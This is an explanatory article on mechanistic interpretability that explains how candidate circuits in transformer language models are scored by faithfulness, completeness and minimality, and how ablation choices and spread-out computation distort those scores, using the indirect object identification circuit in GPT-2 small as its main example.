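# Scoring circuits in language models when a behavior is spread across many partial mechanisms

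## What a circuit is and how it is scored

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside trained neural networks. Researchers who study language models, the networks that predict how a text continues, often look for circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers propose as the source of one behavior, such as choosing the right name to finish a sentence. Most ways of checking such a proposal derive from three criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). A circuit should be faithful (it reproduces the behavior by itself), complete (it includes everything the model uses for the behavior) and minimal (it contains nothing irrelevant).

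Those criteria came from a case in which 26 components produce most of the behavior. In other cases, called spread computation, hundreds or thousands of components each contribute a little, and no small set produces most of the behavior. This makes the same scores much harder to interpret.

### A model as a running sum

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer holds two kinds of machinery. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small conventional neural network) then processes the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on, so the vector, known as the residual stream, is a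 running sum of everything the components have written so far. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for layer i as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads together and m(i) the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model turns the sum into a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities.

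In circuit research, a component is any unit that a researcher can keep or remove. It may be a whole attention head or MLP, a single neuron inside an MLP, or a learned feature, which is a direction in the vector that a second network has picked out as a candidate for a human-readable concept. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the most studied in this literature, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Some researchers work instead with the connections between components, called edges. Because all components read from and write to the same sum, a component in layer 2 has an edge to one in layer 5 even though they are not neighbors, as Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*.

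In any single run, the component outputs in the running sum add up exactly, but the effects of removing them need not. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that changing an early output changes the vector every later component receives, and therefore what that component computes. If removing either of two components alone reduces the model's performance by 10%, removing both might reduce it by 20%, by 60%, or by almost nothing.

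### Removing components

Researchers remove a component by replacing its output with another value as the model runs. This is called ablation, and three replacement values are common.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It needs no extra data, but zero is an arbitrary value for most components, and Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output as a fixed offset. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set but keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the component's output on one other prompt, usually one that differs from the original only in the detail that determines the answer.

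All three ablations remove information, but the replacement value can also carry misleading information. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this second effect "spoofing" and distinguish it from deletion, where the model loses what the component contributed. Either effect can lower performance, which is one reason the same circuit can score very differently under different ablations.

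Running a circuit "by itself" therefore means running the whole model with the complement, everything outside the circuit, ablated. The complement still adds something to the sum, but its contribution is no longer specific to the prompt or, under resample ablation, comes from a different prompt.

### The indirect object task and its 26 heads

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. For the reference set, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Bob went to the store, Carl gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and no single answer is right. They took their averages from these altered sentences because a name repeats in every genuine IOI sentence, and averaging over genuine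 sentences would have preserved that repetition, which is part of the information the model needs.

They measured the behavior by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means that the model prefers the right name, and the difference converts directly into odds, so a value of 3.56 puts "Mary" ahead of "John" by about 35 to 1. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this measure because it suits a model whose components' effects add up. A component that lowers the logit of any repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference, regardless of what the other components do. Probabilities do not add up in this way. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit might raise that token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference also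 ignores components that raise both names equally, such as those that only register that a name should come next. However, it can rise just because the logit of "John" has fallen, so it helps to check the two logits separately as well.

Across 100,000 generated sentences, GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this behavior has 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a group of "name mover" heads copies the remaining name to the output. The circuit also includes two heads that push against the right answer in the intact model and eight backup heads that contribute little unless the name movers are ablated.

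With all the other heads mean-ablated, the circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. That is a 13% shortfall, so the circuit recovered 87%. This score is for the circuit's 26 heads plus all the MLPs, because Wang and colleagues didn't ablate any MLPs in this test. When they did knock out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Faithfulness as a gap and as a ratio

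Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the full model and F(C) for that of the circuit with its complement ablated. The faithfulness score in the IOI study is the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|

and smaller is better. The gap counts overshooting and undershooting alike. Because F is an average over prompts, errors in opposite directions can also cancel, and a circuit that does far too well on half of the prompts and far too badly on the rest could show no gap at all.

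Later papers widely use a ratio instead, in the form given by Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*:

[m(C) − m(empty)] / [m(M) − m(empty)]

Here m is the researcher's chosen measure of the behavior, normally the logit difference, and m(empty) is its value when every component is ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and a score of 1 means it matches the intact model.

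Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4.0, the fully ablated model 1.0, and the circuit 1.9. The circuit recovers 0.9 of the 3.0 gap between the ablated and full models, so its faithfulness is 0.30. Without subtracting the ablated model's baseline score, the result would be 1.9 divided by 4.0, or 0.48. The IOI study's 87% was calculated this second way. Percentages from different papers are comparable only if the papers treated the baseline the same way.

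The ratio can be below 0 or above 1. In this example, a circuit with a logit difference of 4.6 would score 1.2, and one with a logit difference of 0.4 would score −0.2. Scores above 1 typically appear when the circuit leaves out counterweights. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) notes that this happens whenever the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 79 heads keep about 60% of the model's margin, while an enlarged set of 189 heads does better than the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the counterweights can look like a full explanation.

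A small or oddly placed baseline causes a different problem. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) scored circuits in a one-billion-parameter Llama model on individual multiple-choice exam questions. They measured the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and used the model's result on a corrupted version of the question as the baseline.

| Question | Full model | Baseline | Circuit | Ratio |
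|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 |

(The inputs are rounded, so recomputing the ratios gives slightly different values.) On question 1 the model and its baseline differ by only 0.12, so a modest difference between circuit and model produces a ratio above 2. On question 2 the model did better on the corrupted question, which makes the denominator negative, so the circuit scores above 1 even though it did worse than the model. On question 3 the circuit favors wrong answers, while the model puts almost all its probability on the right one. A ratio is hard to judge without the three numbers behind it, so anyone reporting a ratio should report those too.

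Whether 1.2 is a good score depends on what the circuit is for. In *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two purposes: finding the components that help performance, and finding every component that affects it in either direction. A score above 1 is good for the first purpose but an error for the second. Mueller and colleagues also observe that circuit metrics remain largely unstandardized, and this causes the most confusion over completeness.

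### Two tests under the name "completeness"

Wang and colleagues introduced completeness to catch a failure that faithfulness misses. Imagine a model with two separate mechanisms, either of which is enough to produce the behavior. A circuit that contains only one of them is perfectly faithful and still tells half the story. Their remedy was to damage circuit and model in the same way and see whether they stay alike. For every subset K of the circuit, the score

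|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. This is subset completeness. In the example, let K be the whole of the mechanism that the circuit contains. The circuit then has nothing left, while the model carries on with the other mechanism, and the score is large.

The difficulty lies in "every subset". A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of them, so researchers can only sample, and the result depends on how hard they search for bad cases (in the IOI circuit a targeted search found some that random sampling had missed). *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) gives unreliable sampling as the reason why later work turned to a simpler test: ablate the circuit itself, keep everything else, and see how much of the behavior survives. In the normalized form that Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use, removal completeness is

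[m(M without C) − m(empty)] / [m(M) − m(empty)]

and the ideal is 0. A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and removal completeness 0, which makes "high completeness" bad news.

If K is the entire circuit, the subset score becomes |F(empty) − F(M without C)|, which is the absolute value of the removal ratio's numerator. Removal completeness therefore checks only one of the many subsets, and a circuit can pass it even if no one has tested the others.

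Papers use "completeness" for both tests, so readers need to know which test produced a figure before they can interpret it. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) keeps the subset test, whereas *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines completeness as the accuracy that remains when only the complement is in place. *Sparse Transformer* reports removal without the normalization, so a score of 0.2 means that ablating the circuit cut the probability of the right token to a fifth.

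### Minimality

A circuit that contains the whole model passes every test so far. Minimality is the guard against padding, and the obvious version of it, removing each component in turn and checking that something changes, fails for the same reason that faithfulness did. If either of two mechanisms is enough, then removing a component from one of them changes nothing, even though both belong in the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore allow the tester to remove other components first. For each component v in the circuit there should be some set K of the circuit's other components that makes

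|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

large. With K as the whole of one mechanism, each component of the other becomes indispensable and shows up clearly. How large is large enough they leave open; in the IOI circuit, some heads pass with about 1% of the full logit difference.

This test checks whether each component makes a difference, not whether a smaller circuit would work as well. Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. Many recent papers skip the test and report the circuit's size as a fraction of the model, a measure that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also lists under minimality.

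### When a small circuit scores low

For the IOI task, the scores were fairly easy to use because a few dozen heads raised faithfulness most of the way to 1. Small circuits often fall short of that. Marks and colleagues examined an 86-node circuit for subject–verb agreement, which they kept small so that people could label every node. They could identify an intelligible algorithm in it, but its faithfulness was 0.21.

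A larger circuit was available in that case, but in others it is unclear what a larger or better-chosen circuit would achieve. When Wu and Barez applied a standard search method to astronomy exam questions, it needed about 100,000 of the model's 386,713 edges to beat edges picked at random. They thought that either the model needs that many edges to answer such a question or the method was bad at finding the ones that matter. They then ran the search on several rewordings of each question and kept the best circuit. Across nine exam subjects, circuits of 5,000 edges now reached an average of 0.6 on a version of faithfulness bounded between 0 and 1. The standard search had needed 200,000 edges to reach that level, so the search was at fault here. But a better search will not always find a better circuit. If the best small circuit anyone has found recovers 30% of a behavior, the score doesn't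 show whether the search failed or there is no better small circuit to find.

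## What scores to expect for each way a behavior can be spread

A faithfulness of 30% is easier to interpret when compared with the correct scores for invented models whose mechanisms are known. Each of the five models below spreads a behavior in a different way. All have a logit difference of 4.0 when intact and 0 when fully ablated, so a circuit's faithfulness is its logit difference divided by 4. Ablation is also idealized, removing a component's contribution without adding anything misleading.

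| How the behavior is spread | Circuit kept | Faithfulness | Removal completeness (ideal 0) | Cost of one removal from the intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal parts: 100 components of 0.04 logits | any 20 | 20% | 80% | 1% |
| Unequal parts: 1,000 components, contribution proportional to 1/rank | top 24 | 50% | 50% | 13% for the largest, 0.01% for the smallest |
| Either-or: two branches, each enough alone | one branch | 100% | 100% | 0 |
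| Counterweights: +6 logits and −2 logits | 4 of the +6 | 100% | 0% | 1%, up or down |
| Mixed prompts: ten mechanisms, each serving a tenth of prompts | three mechanisms | 30% on average | 70% on average | 10% per mechanism |

### Contributions that add up

If 100 components contribute equally to a behavior, a circuit's faithfulness is proportional to the number of components it includes. Twenty components give 0.8 logits, or 20% of the total, and reaching an 85% threshold takes 85. Every set of 20 scores the same, so no search method can do better than picking components at random. Minimality doesn't distinguish between the components either, because each contributes 1%, about as much as the weakest heads in the IOI circuit. A 1% minimality threshold would accept all 100 components, and a 2% threshold would accept none.

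When contributions simply add, faithfulness and removal completeness sum to 100%, because the complement carries whatever the circuit doesn't. A sum far from 100% is therefore an easily computed sign that contributions don't simply add, though a sum near 100% doesn't prove that they do. In the additive case, removal completeness adds no information beyond faithfulness. Neither does subset completeness, because removing the same components from the circuit and the model lowers both equally. For a 20-component circuit, the gap between them stays at 3.2 logits whichever subset the tester removes.

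Unequal parts are probably a better picture of most real models. If the second component contributes half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, the share held by the top n of 1,000 is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000)

and the denominator is about 7.49. Half of the behavior takes 24 components, 85% takes about 325, and 95% takes about 688. After the first few components, each doubling of the circuit adds only about 9 percentage points. The same model looks sparse to someone who asks for half of the behavior and spread to someone who asks for 95%.

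Requiring every component to be worth at least 1% also conflicts with requiring high faithfulness here. Only the 13 largest components are worth that much, and together they carry 42% of the behavior, so a circuit made only of such components can't be more than 42% faithful. Ranking components by size still helps, because the top 24 together carry 50%, while 24 chosen at random would together carry 2.4% on average.

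### Redundancy, counterweights and mixed prompts

The either-or model is the two-mechanism example that motivates subset completeness. A circuit containing only one branch is perfectly faithful but fails that test. It also fails removal completeness, because ablating that branch leaves 100% of the behavior.

Many small components can also be redundant without forming two separate branches. Suppose that 100 components each write 0.08 logits and a later layer caps the total at 4.0. Any 50 of them reach the cap and score 100%, as do the other 50, even though the computation is spread as widely as in the equal-parts model.

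The counterweight model gives the most misleading scores. Suppose 150 components each add 0.04 logits and 50 each subtract 0.04. A circuit of 100 helpful components has a logit difference of 4.0 and scores 100%, although it leaves out a third of the helpful components and all the opposing ones. Heimersheim and Nanda warn about this effect on faithfulness, but the other tests don't detect the error either. Ablating the circuit leaves components that add 2 logits and components that subtract 2, so removal completeness is a perfect 0. Because the omitted components cancel, the circuit and the model also have equal logit differences after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. Each component in the circuit also meets the 1% threshold for minimality.

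Enlarging the circuit reveals the mistake. Adding the other 50 helpful components raises faithfulness to 150%, and adding the counterweights brings it back to 100%. Ablating the omitted components one by one also reveals it, since each has as large an effect as those inside the circuit. Some researchers instead compare the model's and circuit's full output distributions using KL divergence, which penalizes any deviation. That would reveal the mistake here only if the omitted components also changed other tokens' scores or failed to cancel on individual prompts.

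On mixed prompts, a circuit containing three of the ten mechanisms scores 30% on average, and removing it leaves 70%. A circuit containing 30 of 100 equal parts gives the same two figures. Scores on individual prompts distinguish the two cases, because the equal parts score 30% on every prompt, while the three mechanisms score 100% on three prompts in ten and 0 on the rest. When separate mechanisms handle different prompts, the remedy is to sort the prompts into groups and look for one circuit per group, each of which could be small and fully faithful.

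There is some evidence against a pure version of this case. Li and Subramani (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026) found circuits for individual examples in six tasks and seven models, and circuits for the same task shared many of their components. A broad task, such as exam questions on a whole subject, might still mix mechanisms more than a narrow one.

### What accuracy hides

Accuracy measures only whether the right answer scores higher than the wrong one. In the equal-parts model, keeping only 20 components cuts the margin from 4.0 to 0.8 logits, which lowers the odds in favor of the right name from about 55 to 1 to about 2 to 1. The right name still scores higher on every prompt, so accuracy is 100%, as it would be with a single component contributing 0.04 logits.

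Real contributions vary between prompts, but a few components can still pick the right name on most of them. Suppose that each component's contribution varies independently and normally, with a mean of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.08. Twenty components then pick the right name on about 99% of prompts. Five components pick it on about 87%, which is enough to pass an 85% threshold even though they supply only 5% of the margin.

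Accuracy can also make one component look decisive. If the fully ablated model favors the wrong name by 1 logit, restoring 24 components that contribute 0.04 logits each leaves accuracy unchanged, the 25th produces a tie, and the 26th takes accuracy to 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer continuous measures when searching for a circuit, though they consider accuracy a reasonable way to confirm one, because getting the answer right is in some sense what matters. That seems too generous when the computation is spread out, because a circuit can get every answer right while missing 80% of what makes the model confident.

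### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* names these patterns. It treats a circuit as a set of edges, each running from a sender to a receiver, and sorts the edges that reach a receiver into three kinds of gate. In an AND gate, the receiver works only if every sender is intact. In an OR gate, one intact sender is enough. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes its own amount.

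The paper builds all three gates from two attention heads and a receiver. Each head writes 1, except in the ADDER gate, where one head writes 1.5. In the formulas, x is the sum of what the heads write, and ReLU turns negative numbers into 0.

| Gate | Receiver's output | Both heads intact | One head intact | Neither intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
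| ADDER | ReLU(x) | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 |

Researchers can combine activations from an original and a corrupted prompt in two ways. Noising starts with a run on the original prompt and replaces some activations with those from the corrupted prompt, which is the same operation as resample ablation. It shows which components the behavior needs. Denoising starts with a run on the corrupted prompt and restores some activations from the original, to show which components are enough to bring the behavior back.

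In the table, noising one head takes a gate from "both heads intact" to "one head intact", which changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Denoising one head takes a gate from "neither intact" to "one head intact", which changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate. So noising recovers complete AND and ADDER gates, while denoising recovers complete OR and ADDER gates.

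Most search methods use noising, and how they search determines which edges of an OR gate they find. ACDC tests edges one at a time and permanently deletes those with small effects. Deleting the first OR edge makes the second essential, so which edge ACDC keeps depends on the testing order. EdgePruning learns a mask over all edges together and also keeps one, depending on the mask's starting values. EAP (edge attribution patching) uses gradients to estimate each edge's effect with all the others intact, and it finds neither. Two runs of ACDC or EdgePruning can therefore return different circuits for the same model.

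### How many edges each gate demands

The paper derives the smallest sets of edges that achieve the best possible scores, using removal completeness.

| Gate | Best faithfulness requires | Best removal completeness requires |
|---|---|---|
| AND | every edge | any one edge |
| OR | any one edge | every edge |
| ADDER | every edge | every edge |

If a receiver has 100 senders that form an OR gate, a single edge gives 100% faithfulness. If they form an AND gate, removing a single edge destroys the behavior, so even a circuit with 99 of the edges scores 0 for faithfulness. If they form an ADDER gate with equal parts, each edge left out of the circuit lowers faithfulness by 1 percentage point and leaves 1% of the behavior in place when the circuit is removed. A behavior that depends mainly on a wide ADDER gate therefore has no small faithful circuit, however good the search. If the parts are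 unequal, though, a tester who accepts 85% faithfulness can leave out many of the smallest edges.

The derivation makes two assumptions that can fail when computation is spread out. The first is that the senders of an ADDER gate all push the same way. The counterweight model is an ADDER gate with 200 senders that don't all push the same way, and 100 of them are enough to get perfect scores on both tests. The second is that each ADDER edge has a noticeable effect by itself. If a behavior is split into 100 equal parts of 0.04 logits and a search discards edges worth less than 0.05, both noising and denoising return an empty circuit.

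### Sorting real edges into gates

Noising and denoising find different gates, so we can label edges by comparing the two circuits. An edge found only by noising counts as AND, one found only by denoising counts as OR, and one found by both counts as ADDER.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* tests these labels on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The experiment removed one or two edges with the same label, 30 times for each receiver, and measured the change in the output by KL divergence. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage, and removing a second ADDER edge increased the damage considerably. These results fit the definitions, although the small effect of removing one OR edge is partly expected because noising had already failed to select those edges.

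The labels depend on where each search stops. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising one, some ADDER edges appear only in the noising circuit and are mislabeled as AND. If the denoising circuit is much larger, some are mislabeled as OR. The paper compared a 100-edge noising circuit with denoising circuits of 60 to 140 edges and found acceptably low mislabeling when the sizes were about equal, so it assumes equal sizes throughout. This assumption may work less well for a long tail of small contributions, where many edges lie close to the cutoff and minor measurement differences could change their labels.

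The measured proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges also vary with the search method. ACDC returned nearly equal numbers of each across the paper's three tasks. EAP and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also found few AND edges, which left ADDER edges well ahead. The paper attributes this to ranking, since EdgePruning favors edges with large individual effects and an AND gate's effect is divided among its edges. These proportions therefore don't show how much of GPT-2 small is additive. The more useful result is that ADDER gates had the largest effect on the output under all three methods.

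### Whether real components fall into three gates

The gates are exact only in toy models. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that for any component

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

where the interaction measures how far the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. An ADDER edge has zero interaction. For an AND edge it is positive, because noising does more than denoising, and for an OR edge it is negative. The three gates are thus points on a continuous scale.

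Real heads lie between those points. In the IOI task, name mover head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) had a denoising effect of +2.575 logits and a noising effect of +0.294. A pure OR part would have a noising effect of 0, and a pure ADDER part would have equal denoising and noising effects. These results also fit poorly with the gate paper's IOI circuit, in which the name movers combine at the output as an ADDER gate. The two heads that push against the right answer fit no gate. Their denoising effects are about −0.8 and −1.6. Their interactions are positive, as in an AND gate, but here the positive sign means that the rest of the intact model reduces the harm they do.

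A component's place on the scale also depends on the corrupted prompt. The interaction shrinks as the clean and corrupted prompts become more alike. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues corrupted IOI sentences by swapping the two names, noising and denoising ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.919. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. The same head can therefore look additive in one experiment and redundant in another. Toy models rarely show this problem. In 99 of 129 small transformers compiled from known programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component.

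Results from the same study can be used to check whether faithfulness and removal completeness sum to 100%. Under resample ablation, removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered performance by 4.75 logits, removing the other 118 lowered it by 1.44, and removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. With the all-heads-removed model as the baseline, the circuit's faithfulness is 61% and its removal completeness is −29%. (Wang and colleagues reported 87% faithfulness, but they used mean ablation and no baseline.) The sum is 32%, so the contributions of the circuit and its complement are far from additive even in the field's standard example.

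*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) tested ten IOI heads in all 1,024 combinations. Head 8.6 contributed from 0.32 to about 1.8 logits depending on the state of the other nine, and head 9.6 contributed from −1.2 to +0.2. Most of the heads were redundant in some combinations and synergistic in others, meaning they had a larger effect with particular partners than alone. A single gate label can't describe a head whose interactions vary in this way.

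Their theoretical example is a relation that fits none of the three gates, in which the output is on when an odd number of its three inputs are on. Noising any one input switches the output off, and denoising any one switches it on, so the labeling rule would call all three edges ADDER. But a circuit with one of these edges scores 100%, a circuit with two scores 0%, and a circuit with all three scores 100%. Removing edges in pairs as well as one at a time would reveal the mistake.

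Another rough check is to divide the damage from removing several parts together by the sum of the damage from removing each alone. This ratio is 1/n for n parts of an AND gate, exactly 1 for parts of an ADDER gate, and above 1 for a whole OR gate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a ratio of 1.9 for ablating the IOI name movers together with their backups, which points toward OR. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, reports ratios of 0.963 for one type and 1.27 to 1.48 for two others when ten heads were ablated together. Those figures use KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits, so the ratio can exceed 1 even if the heads' effects on the logits simply add. The check is more reliable on logit differences.

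The term "redundancy" can also mislead. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) uses it for ratios of 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triples in a biology model. Under the gate definitions, removals whose combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects lie between ADDER and AND.

The gates are still useful reference points. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) has since used them to follow how circuits in Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B change during fine-tuning. For scoring a circuit, however, the size of the interactions matters more than the gate label. If the interactions are small, the additive arithmetic applies, and a low score for a small circuit may be correct. If they are large, neither faithfulness nor single removals can show how many components the behavior uses.

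## Choosing what replaces the removed components

Ablation is assumed to be ideal in the five invented models. Real ablations are imperfect, and researchers have to choose several details of the method before they can score any circuit. Depending on those choices, the same circuit can score below 0% or above 100%.

### Six choices behind a faithfulness score

Zhang and Nanda had already compared several of these details in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024). Miller, Chughtai and Saunders tested a larger set in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They list six choices, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared made all six the same way.

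| Choice | Options | The IOI study's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | layers, heads and MLPs, neurons, learned features | attention heads |
| Unit of ablation | nodes (whole components), edges, or complete paths from input to output | nodes |
| Replacement value | zero, a mean, the value on another prompt, random noise | mean over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | all, or only those outside the circuit's description | only those outside |
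| Direction | damage a run on the original prompt, or repair a run on a corrupted one | damage |
| Set | the circuit or its complement | the complement |

Granularity also affects which components stay intact without being counted as part of the circuit. The IOI circuit ran with all of GPT-2 small's MLPs intact. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) scores sets of MLP neurons while leaving every attention head and the early layers' MLPs intact, but it assigns a score of 0 to a model with all heads and neurons ablated. An empty set of neurons could therefore score above 0. Readers need the empty set's score to know how much the chosen neurons add.

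Ablating a node changes what it sends to every later component, while ablating an edge changes what it sends to only one. A node-level test is more lenient because it keeps all the connections between the circuit's components, including those outside the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* measured the difference on 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, in five models from the open Pythia family. Keeping every outgoing edge of any component that supplied at least one circuit edge raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the circuit's edges. This leniency is a bigger problem when computation is spread out, because a circuit with one edge from each of several hundred components may hold 1% of the model's edges, yet the lenient test would run nearly the whole model.

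The direction of patching and the set of components patched together determine what the test measures. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit can sustain the behavior by itself, while denoising the circuit tests whether it can restore the behavior. The denoising test is easier to pass because the restored information can also travel along edges outside the circuit.

### The IOI circuit under other ablations

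Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other combinations of components, positions and replacement values. Ablating edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores. With edges, specified positions and mean ablation, the median score was well over 100%, which is awkward because this combination best matches the circuit Wang and colleagues proposed. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every position also lowered the scores, and some fell below 0%, which means the circuit ranks the wrong name above the right one.

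Even with the original choices, the 87% score depended on smaller details. The score rose steadily with the number of sentences used to compute the mean. It was also higher for sentences where the repeated name comes first than for those where it comes second.

The order of averaging matters as well. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took a percentage:

average of F(C) / average of F(M)

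The alternative is to take a percentage for each prompt and then average:

average of [F(C) / F(M)]

Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the per-prompt percentages, 75% and 200%, gives about 138%. The first method in effect weights each prompt's percentage by the model's logit difference, so prompts where that difference is near zero get little weight. The second weights all prompts equally, so those same prompts can dominate the score. For example, a prompt where the model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.0 scores 10,000%.

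Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages from each prompt gave substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit. A few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent, and the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 percentage points. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. The outliers are due more to small denominators than to the circuit, but the wide middle range is a real weakness. When computation is spread out, scores on individual prompts also distinguish mechanisms that contribute equally on every prompt from mechanisms that each handle different prompts. For that purpose, the gap in logits on each prompt is safer than a percentage.

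Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive. One completes Python documentation in a four-layer model, and at edge level it did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. The other recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. With everything mean-ablated, that model picks the right sport about 33% of the time, as random guessing would. With everything resample-ablated it is right 0% of the time, because the replacement prompt always names an athlete from a different sport. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. (Its discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, not to find a full circuit, so this doesn't refute them.)

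Later work has mostly confirmed that scores are sensitive to the ablation method. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, found that faithfulness varied more under zero ablation than under mean ablation. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, one set of heads scored high when all other heads were zeroed, yet removing that set did much less damage than removing the paper's main circuit. The paper suggests that the high score may reflect redundancy, or that zeroing the other heads removed some that interfere with the task.

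A well-chosen measurement can still be fairly robust to the choice of replacement value, at least for finding backup heads in one well-studied task, IOI. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how likely they were to be backups, using each head's effect after other heads had been ablated. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four replacement values. Ranking heads by ablating them one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753.

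### When the worse circuit gets the better score

A faithfulness score that changes with the choice of ablation could still be useful if it ranked circuits correctly. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. They compared only circuits of equal size, so that no circuit could rank lower simply because it had fewer parts.

Each circuit received two measurements. The first, F, is faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, as minus the KL divergence between the outputs of the model and the circuit. The second, Q, is a behavioral yardstick: the share of answers on 100 other prompts for which the circuit agrees with the full model, including the model's mistakes. If B is the circuit with better behavior and W the one with worse behavior, faithfulness misranks the pair when

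Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In the first experiment, which used no search method, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four language-model tasks and the known circuits of ten small artificial models. In each circuit, they replaced anywhere from one component to 75% of them with components from outside the circuit, then compared the edited circuits in pairs. One of the tasks was Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes a range of years and must choose an ending later than the start. On this task, faithfulness under resample ablation misranked 4.4% of pairs. Under zero ablation it misranked 53.4%, about what random guessing would give. In the misranked pairs, the circuit ranked higher had a Q about 26 percentage points lower on average.

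Zero ablation can rank circuits more accurately than mean ablation. In comparisons that included the published IOI circuit, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

The second experiment compared circuits found by four search methods. These were EAP, ACDC, EAP-IG (which averages EAP's gradients over several steps between the corrupted and original inputs) and Edge-SP (which learns a mask over the edges). The table gives the misranking rates for pairs of circuits from the same method on the four language-model tasks.

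| Search method | Misranked under resample ablation | Under mean ablation | Under zero ablation | Average loss in Q per misranked pair, resample ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 0.9 points |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 2.0 points |

Using a different metric would not have helped much. Under resample ablation, pooled over the methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs, the logit difference 16.4% and the probability difference 17.6%.

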